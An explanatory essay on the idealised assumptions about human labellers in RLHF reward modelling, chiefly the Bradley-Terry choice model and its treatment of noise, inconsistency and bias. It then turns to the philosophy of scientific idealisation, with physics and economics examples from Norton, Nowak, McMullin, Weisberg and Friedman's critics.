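# Idealised assumptions about human feedback in reward modelling, and when idealisation is legitimate

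## What a reward model assumes about its labellers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for what they want but people can recognise it, such as a clear explanation, a tactful reply or a simulated robot doing a backflip. A person compares two outputs and says which is better. A learned function called the reward model uses many such comparisons to learn to give outputs a numerical score, and the AI system learns to produce outputs that score highly.

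The reward model's score stands in for what people want, and how well it does so depends on how their clicks relate to what they want. Most theory about reward models assumes a very simple labeller, who makes no mistakes or only random ones, judges everything by one ranking, and has no systematic bias. Researchers who make these assumptions know that real people don't fit them. A deliberately false assumption of this sort, made for simplicity or to isolate one factor, is called an idealisation.

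### From pairs of answers to a trained policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps for training a language model on preferences. A model that has already learnt to imitate good answers writes two answers to a prompt x, and a labeller picks the better one. The labeller may be a person or a program standing in for one, and the recorded choice is called a preference label.

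The reward model is often a copy of the same language model with one extra layer on top, which outputs a single number r(x, y) for the whole answer y. Fitting adjusts the copy until answers that labellers chose tend to score higher than those they passed over.

Then comes the reinforcement learning. The system in training, seen as a rule for choosing outputs, is the policy. It writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. Nobody labels these new answers. The reward model learnt from answers that the starting policy wrote, and its scores for very different answers may be little better than guesses. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the starting policy, and the policy maximises

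average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ the starting policy and λ the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over answers that the new policy writes, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one favours answers that the old one rarely gave. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it holds the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

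The policy that maximises this objective writes each answer with probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). If the starting policy writes two answers equally often and their scores differ by 1, then at λ = 1 the trained policy writes the higher-scoring one 73% of the time it writes either. At λ = 0.1 the odds are about 22,000 to one. When the penalty is light, a small consistent error in the scores can therefore cause a very large error in behaviour.

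Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the solution so that the reward equals λ times the log of the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the starting policy's, plus a constant for each prompt. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the preference labels. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, this removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. DPO keeps the same formula for how labellers choose, so developers who use it make the same assumptions about people.

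### The Bradley-Terry formula

That formula is usually the Bradley-Terry model:

P(labeller picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

The inverse temperature, β, sets how reliably labellers pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows their error rate approaches zero. When β = 1, labellers pick A over B 50% of the time if the two are equally good, 73% of the time if A's reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3.

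The probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward gap. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves them unchanged, so it is common to set β to 1 and let the rewards absorb the scale. (Rafailov and colleagues use β for the penalty weight, which is λ above.) Adding the same amount to every answer's score for one prompt also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so labels can determine the differences between those scores but not their absolute level.

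To fit the reward model, developers minimise the loss

loss = − average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

which is small when the formula gave a high probability to the choices that labellers really made. Suppose the reward model scores A above B by 3. A label for A then adds 0.05 to the sum, and a label for B adds 3.05. Confident scores are cheap when labellers agree with them and expensive when they don't.

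Now suppose 100 labellers judge the same pair and 73 pick A. The loss is lowest at a reward gap of almost exactly 1, since any larger gap raises the loss on the 27 dissenting labels by more than it lowers the loss on the other 73. The rate of disagreement therefore determines the size of the gap. When each pair has only one label, the network has to estimate that rate from similar pairs, but training still treats disagreement as a measure of how close the two answers are.

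The formula is far older than machine learning from human feedback. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in the 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and R. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice in 1959. Statisticians have since applied it to wine tasting, journal citations and animal behaviour.

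In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied deep reinforcement learning to rewards learnt from human comparisons, which others had already done on much smaller problems without it. They had people compare pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They then fitted a neural network to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, and likened the resulting scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

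### Noise, inconsistency and bias

It is easy to run the three idealisations together as "labellers are rational". They come apart in ordinary labelling work.

Noise is random error, which averages out with enough labels. For example, a labeller near the end of her shift might skim two summaries of a news article and pick the one that leaves out the main point, when she would have picked the other the next morning.

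Labellers can be inconsistent even when they make no slips. Another labeller prefers recipe A to recipe B because it is shorter, B to C because it gives exact quantities, and C to A because it suggests a substitute for eggs. He would make the same three judgements tomorrow, but no one can score the recipes so that the one he prefers has the higher score in every comparison. Pooling labels from two people with opposite tastes can cause a similar problem, even if each person is consistent.

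Bias is error in a consistent direction. A labeller comparing two answers about tax law cannot check either, so she picks the one that sounds more confident. Her colleagues do the same, so collecting ten thousand more labels from them would not remove the preference for confidence.

The Bradley-Terry model allows for noise in the labels, but only one kind. The chance of an error depends only on the reward gap, not on the time of day, the length of the text or the person judging. It also falls towards zero as the gap widens. At β = 1 and a gap of 6, it is about 0.25%. Christiano and colleagues considered this last feature unrealistic from the start, because people go on making some errors however obvious the answer. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller responds at random. Half of those random responses will be right by luck, so agreement with the better option levels off at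 95%. At a gap of 3, agreement is 91%, compared with 95% under the plain formula.

The formula still requires a strict kind of consistency, in which the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C equal the odds of A beating C. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, each of those comparisons has odds of 2.7 to 1, so labellers must pick A over C at 7.4 to 1, or 88% of the time. Cycles can still occur by chance. With these scores, one label for each pair will form a cycle about 13% of the time. But the formula requires cycles in the two directions to be equally likely, and the man with the recipes always cycles in the same direction, so no choice of scores fits him.

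Consistency is one of the premises from which the formula follows. Hamilton and colleagues recount that in 1955 I. J. Good derived the Bradley-Terry model from the rule about multiplying odds. Luce's axiom, which implies that the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available, also yields the model.

In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert goes through the conditions under which a single utility function can represent a person's preferences and concludes that essentially none of them hold for preference labels. Preferences change during and after labelling, depend on how the interface frames the choice, and can be circular on complicated questions, with a labeller preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

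The Bradley-Terry model also keeps the assumption that labellers are unbiased, because r is used both to predict what labellers pick and to represent what people want. Suppose a short answer is truly better than a long one by 1, but labellers like length and in effect give the long answer a bonus of 2. They will pick the long answer 73% of the time. Their labels fit the formula exactly, with the bonus included in the reward, and nothing in the labels separates the bonus from the rest. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of this reward more precise but doesn't remove the bonus.

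Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, wrote that most of the field treated people as noisy but unbiased, goal-driven and rationally consistent, a model they call "of course, wrong". (A Boltzmann distribution over two options is the Bradley-Terry formula.) Researchers kept using it mainly because, as the two also noted, simple models of people make learning tractable. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, illustrates the drawback. Its learner fits the Bradley-Terry model with no information about the type or degree of the teacher's irrationality, which can lead to poor inference.

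These distinctions matter even when interpreting a reward model's accuracy. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reported that reward models of that period usually matched at most 60–75% of the labels held back from training. If every held-back pair had a reward gap of 1, even the true reward would match only 73% of the labels. Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish a nearly perfect model of noisy labellers from a weak model of careful ones, or from a fair model of labellers who want different things. Lambert and Calandra called for work on the upper bounds on accuracy for different kinds of preference data.

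### How much developers still rely on people's labels

These assumptions still matter because developers still use human labels, though people now supply a smaller part of the training signal than the original recipe suggests. For mathematics and code, an automatic check on the answer or a passing test can serve as the reward. Lambert, whose course material runs into 2026, says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as with two poems or two tones of voice. Some preference pairs now need no human judge either, because a program can mark a correct solution as better than an incorrect one, or an answer that obeys an instruction to write in lower case as better than one that ignores it. Lambert says almost everyone who collects comparisons reduces them to "chosen" and "rejected" and trains with the Bradley-Terry loss.

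Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 states that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The training material it lists also includes synthetic data from other models and a written constitution that describes the values the model should follow. The card does not report what share of the preference labels came from people rather than AI systems, so outsiders cannot calculate it. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of the modern pipeline, and very few open models are released with their human labels and the method behind them.

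Some systems largely replace preference labels with written rubrics, which are lists of criteria against which an AI model grades an answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a grader that learns from several frontier models. Each model scores every answer against the rubric, and the median score becomes the training target. Automatic checks cover the criteria that allow them. Taking the median reduces the noise from any one model but doesn't correct a bias that all the models share.

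Other rubrics depend on preference labels indirectly. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair and refines or discards any that fail to recover the original label. *CDRRM* (2026) applies a similar filter and calls the label "ground-truth". *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a rubric generator for emotionally supportive dialogue, which earns a higher reward when its rubric favours the same response as the label. Under methods like these, a rubric that correctly disagrees with a mistaken label counts as a failure. They therefore bring back the assumption that labels are free of error, which the Bradley-Terry model had at least weakened.

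Developers still train on human judgements, directly or through rubrics, and much of the theory assumes that labellers make either no errors or only those the Bradley-Terry model allows. Few researchers would claim that this assumption is true. What can we learn about training on real people's labels from a theorem or experiment that depends on it?

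## Idealisation, approximation and concretisation in science

Philosophers of science have debated for decades when idealisation is legitimate. Most of their examples come from physics, where one can often calculate how much error a false assumption causes. We can introduce the main terms with the example of a falling stone.

### Norton's falling body

Suppose a stone of unit mass falls from rest through air that resists it in proportion to its speed. Its speed v obeys

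dv/dt = g − kv

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k is the strength of the resistance. Gravity adds speed at the rate g, and the air takes it away at the rate kv. The solution, written out as a series, is

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

When k is small and the stone has not been falling for long, every term after the first is tiny, which leaves v = gt. With g = 9.8 m/s² and k = 0.1 per second, the stone's speed after one second is 9.33 m/s. The short formula gives 9.8 m/s, about 5% too high. After ten seconds the stone is falling at 62 m/s, but the short formula gives 98 m/s.

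In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2011) discusses the formula v = gt for the speed of a falling stone. The formula can be an inexact statement about the real stone, which he calls an approximation. It can also be an exact statement about a different stone that falls in a vacuum and whose speed resembles the real stone's for a while. Norton uses the word "idealization" only for this second stone. Most writers use the word more widely, so it is clearer to call the stone in the vacuum an idealising system.

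The distinction between approximation and idealisation matters, even though the numbers are the same either way, because a substitute system has other properties besides the one we wanted. The stone in the vacuum gains speed for ever, while the real stone's speed levels off at g/k, or 98 m/s. Anyone who uses the imagined stone to reason about the real one has to know which properties carry over. Norton gives the example of a clay brick, which can stand in for a wooden block if we want to know how the block stacks but not how it floats.

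He adds that one can always turn an idealising system back into an approximation by keeping the inexact description and discarding the substitute system. The reverse doesn't always work. A colony of bacteria that doubles at regular intervals grows roughly as n(0)e^(kt), where k is now the growth rate. The law is inexact because the number of bacteria must be whole, and the fractional error shrinks as the colony grows. But an infinite colony can't serve as a system that the law describes perfectly, because the law then reduces to "infinity = infinity", from which nobody can calculate a growth rate.

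### Three limits

The bacteria are an example of a general problem. Scientists often construct an idealising system by taking some quantity to zero or infinity, and Norton uses three shapes to illustrate what can happen. Each starts as a sphere of radius 1, which he enlarges without end while tracking the ratio of its surface area to its volume.

First he stretches the sphere into a capsule, a cylinder of length a with a hemisphere at each end. The ratio is

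(2πa + 4π) / (πa + 4π/3)

which is 2.57 at a = 1, 2.12 at a = 10 and 2.01 at a = 100. It approaches 2. The capsule itself approaches an infinitely long cylinder of radius 1, and the ratio for that cylinder is also 2. The limit of the property agrees with the property of the limit system, so the infinite cylinder is a good idealising system for a long capsule.

Next he expands the sphere equally in all directions. The ratio is 3/r, which approaches zero as the radius r grows. But an infinitely large sphere cannot exist, because a sphere consists of the points at some fixed distance from a centre, and no point in space is infinitely far from the centre. Zero is still a good approximation to the ratio for a very large sphere, but there is no idealising system.

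The last shape is the most misleading, because a limit system exists and looks right but has the wrong ratio of surface area to volume. Norton stretches the sphere in one direction into a cigar-shaped ellipsoid of half-length a. For large a, the surface area is close to π²a and the volume is 4πa/3, so the ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The ellipsoid approaches the same infinite cylinder as the capsule did, but the cylinder's ratio is 2, which is about 15% too low for every very long ellipsoid.

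The discrepancy arises because the ellipsoid tapers along its whole length, whereas the infinite cylinder does not taper. Halfway from the centre to the tip, the ellipsoid's radius is 0.87, however long the ellipsoid gets. As it lengthens, any fixed stretch near the middle becomes more like a cylinder, but the tapering part grows in proportion to the whole.

Nguyen and Frigg (2020), in *Unlocking Limits*, give a more everyday example. Someone wants to carpet a staircase that rises one metre over a horizontal distance of one metre. It has so many steps that she treats it as a smooth slope, whose length is √2, or about 1.41 metres. But the treads always add up to one metre and so do the risers, so she needs two metres of carpet however many steps there are, and her estimate is 29% too short.

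They also set out when reasoning from an extreme case is safe. The property must approach some value as the quantity approaches its extreme, the extreme system must exist and have a value for that property, and the two values must be equal. The error then stays within any chosen tolerance for systems close enough to the extreme.

The falling stone meets these conditions, but how close to zero the resistance must be depends on what we want to predict. If k is below 0.02 per second, we can ignore resistance and still predict the speed after one second to within 0.1 m/s. For the same accuracy after ten seconds, k must be about a hundred times smaller. The claim that air resistance is negligible is therefore incomplete until we specify how long the stone falls and how much error is acceptable.

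Similar failures occur in real physics. In one calculation about dilute gases, physicists treat the molecules as hard spheres and let their number grow while their diameter shrinks to zero. When two spheres collide, the unknowns are the three components of each sphere's velocity afterwards, six in total. Conservation of momentum and energy supplies four equations, and the direction in which the spheres touch determines the rest. Points of zero size don't touch in any particular direction, so the outcome of a collision is undetermined in the limiting gas, although it is determined in every gas in the sequence.

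Norton concludes that physicists should give up infinite systems of this kind and keep only the limiting values, because an infinite system is redundant if its properties match those values and misleading if they don't. The best-known reply concerns phase transitions such as boiling, for which the mathematical physicist David Ruelle held that infinite systems are necessary because only they have perfectly sharp transitions.

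Norton answers with a toy example, the function (x/L)^(2n). It is smooth for every finite n, but at n = 1,000 it is about two billionths at x = 0.99L and over 400 million at x = 1.01L. A function that jumps at L describes this very well, and we can use it without supposing that n is ever infinite. On his view, the change when real water boils is likewise too rapid for anyone to distinguish from a jump, but it is never quite a jump because a real pot of water contains finitely many molecules.

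### Nowak's scheme

Norton's distinction helps us see what a false assumption refers to, but not how to get from the simplified case back to the real one. The Polish philosopher Leszek Nowak (1943–2009) proposed a general procedure for this, which he claimed to find in Galileo's physics and Marx's *Capital*. *Review of Krzysztof Brzechczyn, Idealization XIII* (Borbone, 2011) summarises it in three steps: introduce idealising assumptions, formulate a law that holds under them, and gradually make the law more realistic. Nowak called the last step concretisation, though many later authors call it de-idealisation.

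De Donato Rodríguez (2011), in *Idealization within a Structuralist Perspective*, writes the scheme out formally. Let F be the quantity to be explained, H the main factor it depends on, and p₁ to pₙ the disturbing factors. The most idealised law, Tₙ, sets all the disturbing factors to zero, and each later law readmits one of them:

Tₙ: if p₁ = 0, …, pₙ₋₁ = 0 and pₙ = 0, then F = fₙ(H)

Tₙ₋₁: if p₁ = 0, …, pₙ₋₁ = 0 and pₙ ≠ 0, then F = fₙ₋₁(H, pₙ)

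…

T₀: if p₁ ≠ 0, …, pₙ ≠ 0, then F = f₀(H, pₙ, …, p₁)

Removing a condition therefore always comes with a new formula that includes the readmitted factor. Researchers rarely reach T₀. At some point they stop adding factors and say that the latest formula holds approximately because the remaining disturbances are small enough to ignore.

In the case of free fall, F is the distance s that a stone has fallen and H is the time t. Textbooks state Galileo's law as s = gt²/2. In Nowak's form it becomes

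T₂: if air resistance is zero and gravity is constant, then s = gt²/2

Readmitting air resistance of the kind in Norton's example gives

T₁: if air resistance is kv and gravity is constant, then s = (g/k)t − (g/k²)(1 − e^(−kt))

As k approaches zero, this formula approaches gt²/2, so the old law is a special case of the new one. The new law also lets us calculate the old law's error. At k = 0.1 per second, Galileo's formula overstates the distance by 3% after one second and by 36% after ten.

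The remaining condition is that gravity is constant. Gravity actually weakens with height, and one generally has to solve the equation numerically once it includes both this and air resistance. For a stone dropped from one kilometre, gravity changes by only about 0.03% over the fall, so a physicist can stop at T₁ and say that s is approximately equal to the formula. The treatment of the air is also idealised, since resistance grows more nearly with the square of the speed for most ordinary falling objects.

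Niiniluoto (2018), in *Explanation by Idealized Theories*, notes that Nowak read the "if" in these laws as the conditional of elementary logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. On that reading, "if there is no air resistance, stones fall upwards" is true wherever there is air, so Nowak had to invent a special notion of truth to rescue his laws. Niiniluoto prefers to read them as claims about what would happen if the conditions did hold, which makes Galileo's law simply true and a law about stones falling upwards false.

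Niiniluoto also applies the scheme to gases. The ideal gas law, pV = RT, relates the pressure p of one mole of gas to its volume V and temperature T, with R a constant. It assumes that molecules don't attract one another (a = 0) and take up no space (b = 0). Allowing for attraction gives pV = RT − a/V. Allowing for molecular size as well gives van der Waals' law, (p + a/V²)(V − b) = RT. The corrections are small when the gas is thinly spread. For carbon dioxide at 300 K and 25 litres per mole, the ideal law gives a pressure only 0.4% higher than van der Waals' law does.

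In its simple form, the scheme implies that a researcher can remove false assumptions one at a time and that each removal brings the law closer to the truth. Wajzer (2024), in *On Leszek Nowak’s Conception of the Unity of Science*, disputes both claims, arguing that many idealising assumptions cannot be concretised at all and that concretisation does not always improve a theory's explanations or predictions.

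Some assumptions are hard to remove. The earliest models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, because without it Einstein's equations are extremely hard to solve exactly. Luo and Chua (2026) explain in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that physicists can hardly turn such symmetries into an adjustable quantity, like k, that they could raise gradually from zero. Assumptions can also be so entangled that no one can change one without changing others.

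In other cases, researchers can write the more realistic equation but can't solve it. Niiniluoto discusses a pendulum whose air resistance grows with the square of its speed. The extra term is easy to add, but the new equation has no exact solution and the usual methods of approximation fail. He thinks the new model may still be closer to the truth, but it doesn't help a physicist who wants a prediction.

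The gas law shows how concretisation can make predictions worse. The table gives the pressure, in bar, of one mole of carbon dioxide in half a litre, calculated with textbook values of a and b.

| Law | At 300 K | At 1,000 K |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas (no attraction, no molecular size) | 49.9 | 166 |
| Attraction included | 35.3 | 152 |
| Attraction and molecular size included | 40.0 | 167 |

At 300 K, adding attraction to the ideal gas law brings the predicted pressure closer to van der Waals' figure, though it overshoots. At 1,000 K, the ideal law is within 1% of that figure, and adding attraction alone increases the error to 9%. Attraction lowers the pressure and molecular size raises it, and at this temperature the two effects nearly cancel. A researcher who corrected only one false assumption here would have a more realistic law but a less accurate prediction.

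Nowak also assumed that researchers can rank factors by importance and add them back in that order. De Donato Rodríguez objects that researchers often don't know how influential a factor is before they study it. The scheme also gives no general rule for deriving the corrected formula from the old one; in the case of the stone, Newton's mechanics provided the derivation.

The historian and philosopher Krzysztof Brzechczyn, whose work Borbone describes, considers cases in which the weaker factors together outweigh the strongest one, and uses this idea to explain the rise of an economy based on serf labour in sixteenth-century Central Europe. In such cases, even if the factors are ranked correctly, a model containing only the strongest would be a poor place to start.

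### McMullin and the Bohr atom

The philosopher Ernan McMullin gave a similar account in 1985 without Nowak's formal apparatus. Jebeile and Kennedy (2015), in *Explaining with Models*, group the two as defenders of a "de-idealization thesis". McMullin used "Galilean idealisation" to mean deliberately simplifying something complicated to understand it at least in part. According to Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, McMullin's main distinction is between simplifying the model, for instance by leaving out friction, and simplifying the world itself, by building an experiment that removes most of the friction. In both cases, the complications can be added back later.

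McMullin's best-known example is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, in which an electron circles a nucleus like a planet around the sun. Luo and Chua list its false assumptions. The nucleus stays perfectly still, as if it were infinitely heavy. The electron obeys Newton's mechanics although it moves fast enough for relativity to matter. And it doesn't radiate energy while it stays in its orbit, although the electrical theory of the time required any circling charge to do so. Bohr could still calculate the energies the atom can have:

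E = −13.6 eV / n², with n = 1, 2, 3, …

In Bohr's model of hydrogen, when the electron drops from one energy level to another, the atom emits light at a frequency fixed by the difference in energy between them. Bohr derived the constant that governs hydrogen's spectral lines from the electron's mass and charge, the speed of light and Planck's constant, and his result agreed closely with the measured value. Luo and Chua consider this agreement a main reason physicists adopted the model.

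Bohr's original theory implied that a certain constant for ionised helium, which has a single electron like hydrogen, should be exactly four times that for hydrogen. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler soon objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr replied by dropping the assumption that the nucleus stays still. A helium nucleus is about four times as heavy as a hydrogen nucleus, so it moves less, and accounting for this difference gives a predicted ratio of 4.0016.

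Arnold Sommerfeld's extension of 1916 went further. He replaced Newton's mechanics with relativity and worked out the energies of elliptical orbits. To a close approximation, his result is

E = −(13.6 eV / n²) · [1 + (α²/n²)(n/q − 3/4)]

where α, about 1/137, is the electron's speed in the lowest orbit as a fraction of the speed of light. The whole number q runs from 1 to n and fixes how elongated the orbit is. If α were zero, the bracket would equal 1 and Bohr's formula would return. For n = 2, Bohr had a single level at −3.4 eV. Sommerfeld has two, one for each value of q, separated by about 0.000045 eV. The gap is roughly one part in 75,000 of the energy itself, and it accounts for the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, in which apparently single lines turn out under close inspection to be double or multiple.

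On McMullin's account, Sommerfeld's correction helps to justify using Bohr's model, because dropping a false assumption changed the energies only slightly, so Bohr's success did not depend on it. Philosophers disagree about whether scientists must check their idealisations in this way before relying on them, but here the check also shows how large the error was. Many other idealisations remained. For example, both men treated the nucleus as having no internal structure.

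*How Sommerfeld extended Bohr's model of the atom (1913–1916)* (Eckert, 2014) recounts that Sommerfeld wanted a theory of the Zeeman and Stark effects, in which a magnetic or electric field splits a spectral line into several. His central idea was that the line already consists of several coinciding frequencies, which the field separates. He had not set out to repair this assumption, and the sequence of a simplified model followed by its correction is clearer in retrospect than it was to the people involved.

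McMullin also argued that a model can be improved in this way only if it already fits the real structure of what it describes, so a run of successful corrections is evidence for its basic picture. The Bohr atom is an awkward case for this stronger claim. Vickers, in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, points out that Sommerfeld's full formula is exactly the one Paul Dirac's quantum theory yielded in 1928. Yet Sommerfeld's central assumption, that the electron follows a definite ellipse, was not even approximately true. Dirac's derivation also depends on the electron's spin, which nobody had proposed in 1916.

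Physicists have called the agreement a remarkable coincidence, and BSPS's *Sommerfeld's Miracle* reports that it has even been called a "cosmic joke". The agreement is good evidence that Bohr's energies were nearly right and that neglecting relativity introduced little error into them. It is much weaker evidence that electrons follow orbits, because Sommerfeld never tested that assumption by relaxing it.

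### Weisberg's three kinds

Nowak and McMullin both expect researchers to replace idealisations eventually. In *Three Kinds of Idealization*, Weisberg (2007) argued that scientists also idealise for other reasons, and that philosophers disagreed about idealisation partly because they were describing different practices. He distinguished Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models idealisation. In *Idealization*, Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) write that each kind needs its own justification.

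Galilean idealisation, in Weisberg's sense, temporarily simplifies a problem to make it easy enough to solve. The eventual aim is as complete a description as possible. For example, Ladyman's *Idealization* mentions that biologists often treat the fitness of individuals as independent of population size. The exponential law of bacterial growth makes this assumption, and it fails once the colony begins to run out of food. Biologists who can measure the food supply and solve a harder equation have a reason to drop the assumption.

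Minimalist idealisation aims to isolate the few causes that make a difference. Suppose a biologist explains why a bird species usually lays four eggs by showing that four eggs leave the most surviving chicks. Her model includes natural selection but leaves out migration and chance changes in a small population. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, describes the usual defence of such models, which is that adding the missing factors would barely change the prediction. If that is true, a fuller model would not explain the four eggs any better, and the extra detail might hide the cause that matters. The biologist therefore has no reason to remove the idealisation, even if she could.

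Whether a model has captured a real cause can be unclear. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households of two kinds occupy the squares of a checkerboard and move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Sharply divided neighbourhoods form even when everyone would tolerate a fairly mixed neighbourhood. Niiniluoto reports that Weisberg defends the model as an explanation because the checkerboard resembles real cities in relevant ways. Niiniluoto thinks the two have no attributes in common, in which case the model would offer at most an analogy.

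Scientists who use multiple-models idealisation keep several incompatible models of the same thing, because no single model serves every purpose. Nuclear physicists treat the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid to estimate how its total binding energy varies with its size. They treat its protons and neutrons as moving almost independently in separate shells when they want to explain why nuclei with certain numbers of either are unusually stable. A nucleus can't literally be both, but physicists accept the contradiction because a model that gains in accuracy, generality or simplicity often loses in one of the others.

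A single equation can belong to more than one of these kinds, and Niiniluoto observes that Nowak's treatment of free fall fits two. A gunner who ignores air resistance because she can't yet solve the full equation is making a Galilean idealisation, which she should give up once she has a computer to solve it. A teacher who ignores air resistance to show students the effect of gravity alone is making a minimalist idealisation. He can keep using s = gt²/2 for that purpose indefinitely, but it would be a mistake to use it to aim a gun.

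## When a false assumption is justified

Philosophers and scientists have proposed several rules for telling cases like the gunner's from cases like the teacher's. The boldest came from an economist, who held that an assumption's realism doesn't matter.

### Friedman's defence and Musgrave's reply

Economic theory commonly assumes that firms maximise their expected returns. By the mid-twentieth century, critics were citing studies which found that real firms did not. Milton Friedman answered them in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, arguing that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. He also wrote that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions".

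Friedman compared the assumption about firms with the vacuum in Galileo's law of falling bodies. The law works well for a cannonball dropped through air and badly for a feather, and physicists don't reject it just because air exists. If the resistance k in Norton's formula is 0.01 per second for the cannonball and 10 for the feather, then after one second v = gt gives a speed that is 0.5% too high for the cannonball and about ten times the true speed for the feather.

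The comparison also shows a weakness in Friedman's rule. A physicist who knows that the law leaves out air resistance can predict that it will fail for feathers and parachutes. A physicist who knows only that it has worked for cannonballs has no reason to expect it to fail for parachutes.

In *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, Mäki (2019) adds that Friedman's analogy pairs the wrong items. The assumption that firms have no motives besides profit corresponds to the absence of air, while the profit motive itself corresponds to gravity. A critic who reports that firms don't pursue maximum profit is therefore questioning the counterpart of gravity, which is a more serious complaint than pointing out that there is some air. Friedman's essay allows a more cautious reading, on which economists should leave out only the unimportant forces. In the earlier *Unrealistic assumptions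 and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki argues that the essay's claims are inconsistent enough for readers to assemble several different positions from them.

Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, traced Friedman's position to a failure to distinguish three kinds of assumption. Economists make a negligibility assumption when they claim that a factor has too little effect on the phenomenon under study to matter. They make a domain assumption when they specify where the theory applies. They make a heuristic assumption when they simplify something to help develop the theory and expect to relax the assumption later.

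Mäki's example is an economy with no foreign trade, and a simple formula shows how differently one would test each claim. Suppose a government spends an extra £1 billion. The people who receive it spend a share c of it, the people who receive that money spend a share c again, and so on. In a closed economy, total income rises by

1 + c + c² + … = 1/(1 − c)

billion pounds, or £2.5 billion when c = 0.6. If people spend a share m of each extra pound on imports, only c − m stays in the country at each round, and the total is 1/(1 − c + m). The closed formula therefore overstates the effect by a fraction m/(1 − c).

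An economist who calls trade negligible has to measure m and work out the error. With c = 0.6, the formula's result is 5% too high when m = 0.02 and 100% too high when m = 0.4. Whether 5% is negligible depends on what the government wants to know.

If she says instead that the formula covers only economies with almost no foreign trade, a bad forecast for a small trading nation doesn't count against her. But she has to show that the economy she is discussing has almost no foreign trade and that the formula works for such economies. The world economy as a whole qualifies, since there is no other economy for it to trade with.

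If the closed economy is only a first step, checking its forecasts tests very little. The important test is whether she can produce the next version, which here is one symbol longer, and whether that version predicts well.

The economist can easily slide from her original claim to weaker ones, even if each reply she gives is honest. When her forecast fails for a trading nation, she may reply that the theory never covered such countries. When a critic points out that this excludes nearly every country, she may say that the theory was only a first step.

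Mäki adds that the assumption may make the mathematics tractable. Even when true, this can be a poor excuse, since the open formula above is no harder to solve than the closed one. He also points out that an economist can make any of these claims without asserting that the economy really is closed. An economist can therefore hold a true belief about a false assumption, and critics should test that belief.

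### What the idealisation is for

Mäki compares idealisations to the controls in a laboratory experiment. Setting a factor to zero on paper isolates the other factors, much as a vacuum pump does by removing air. But scientists isolate factors for different purposes, and a critic who mistakes a model's purpose will fault it for failing to do something it was never meant to do.

Johann Heinrich von Thünen's nineteenth-century model of farming has a flat, evenly fertile plain with one town at its centre, no rivers, and perfectly rational farmers. Suppose a hectare of vegetables would earn £100 next to the town and loses £10 to transport for every kilometre away from it, while a hectare of grain would earn £40 and loses £2. The crops then form rings around the town, with vegetables grown out to 7.5 km, where both crops earn £25, and grain from there to 20 km, beyond which neither is worth growing.

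Real farmland is much less tidy. If an economist wants to explain why vegetables tend to grow near towns, the explanation is the trade-off between earnings and transport costs, and the idealisations are defensible as long as rivers and hills don't outweigh it. Mäki calls a model used this way a minimal model. The economist can also lay the rings over a map and ask why the vegetable belt runs ten kilometres further down the valley than the model predicts. The explanation is now a river, which the model leaves out, and the model serves as a benchmark.

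The sociologist Max Weber proposed using the perfectly rational person as a benchmark, so that the effects of error and emotion would show up as departures from it. A benchmark can be far from the truth and still be useful, as long as someone measures the departures.

Mäki treats Schelling's checkerboard model only as a demonstration of how segregation could arise. If sharply divided neighbourhoods can form among tolerant people, nobody can infer intolerance from the division alone. That conclusion doesn't require the checkerboard to resemble any real city, but showing that Schelling's mechanism had divided a particular city would require separate evidence.

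### Agreement among false models

A false assumption is easier to justify when someone can write down the fuller model and calculate the error. Population biologists in the 1960s often couldn't. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, guessed that a faithful model of several evolving species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would each take a lifetime.

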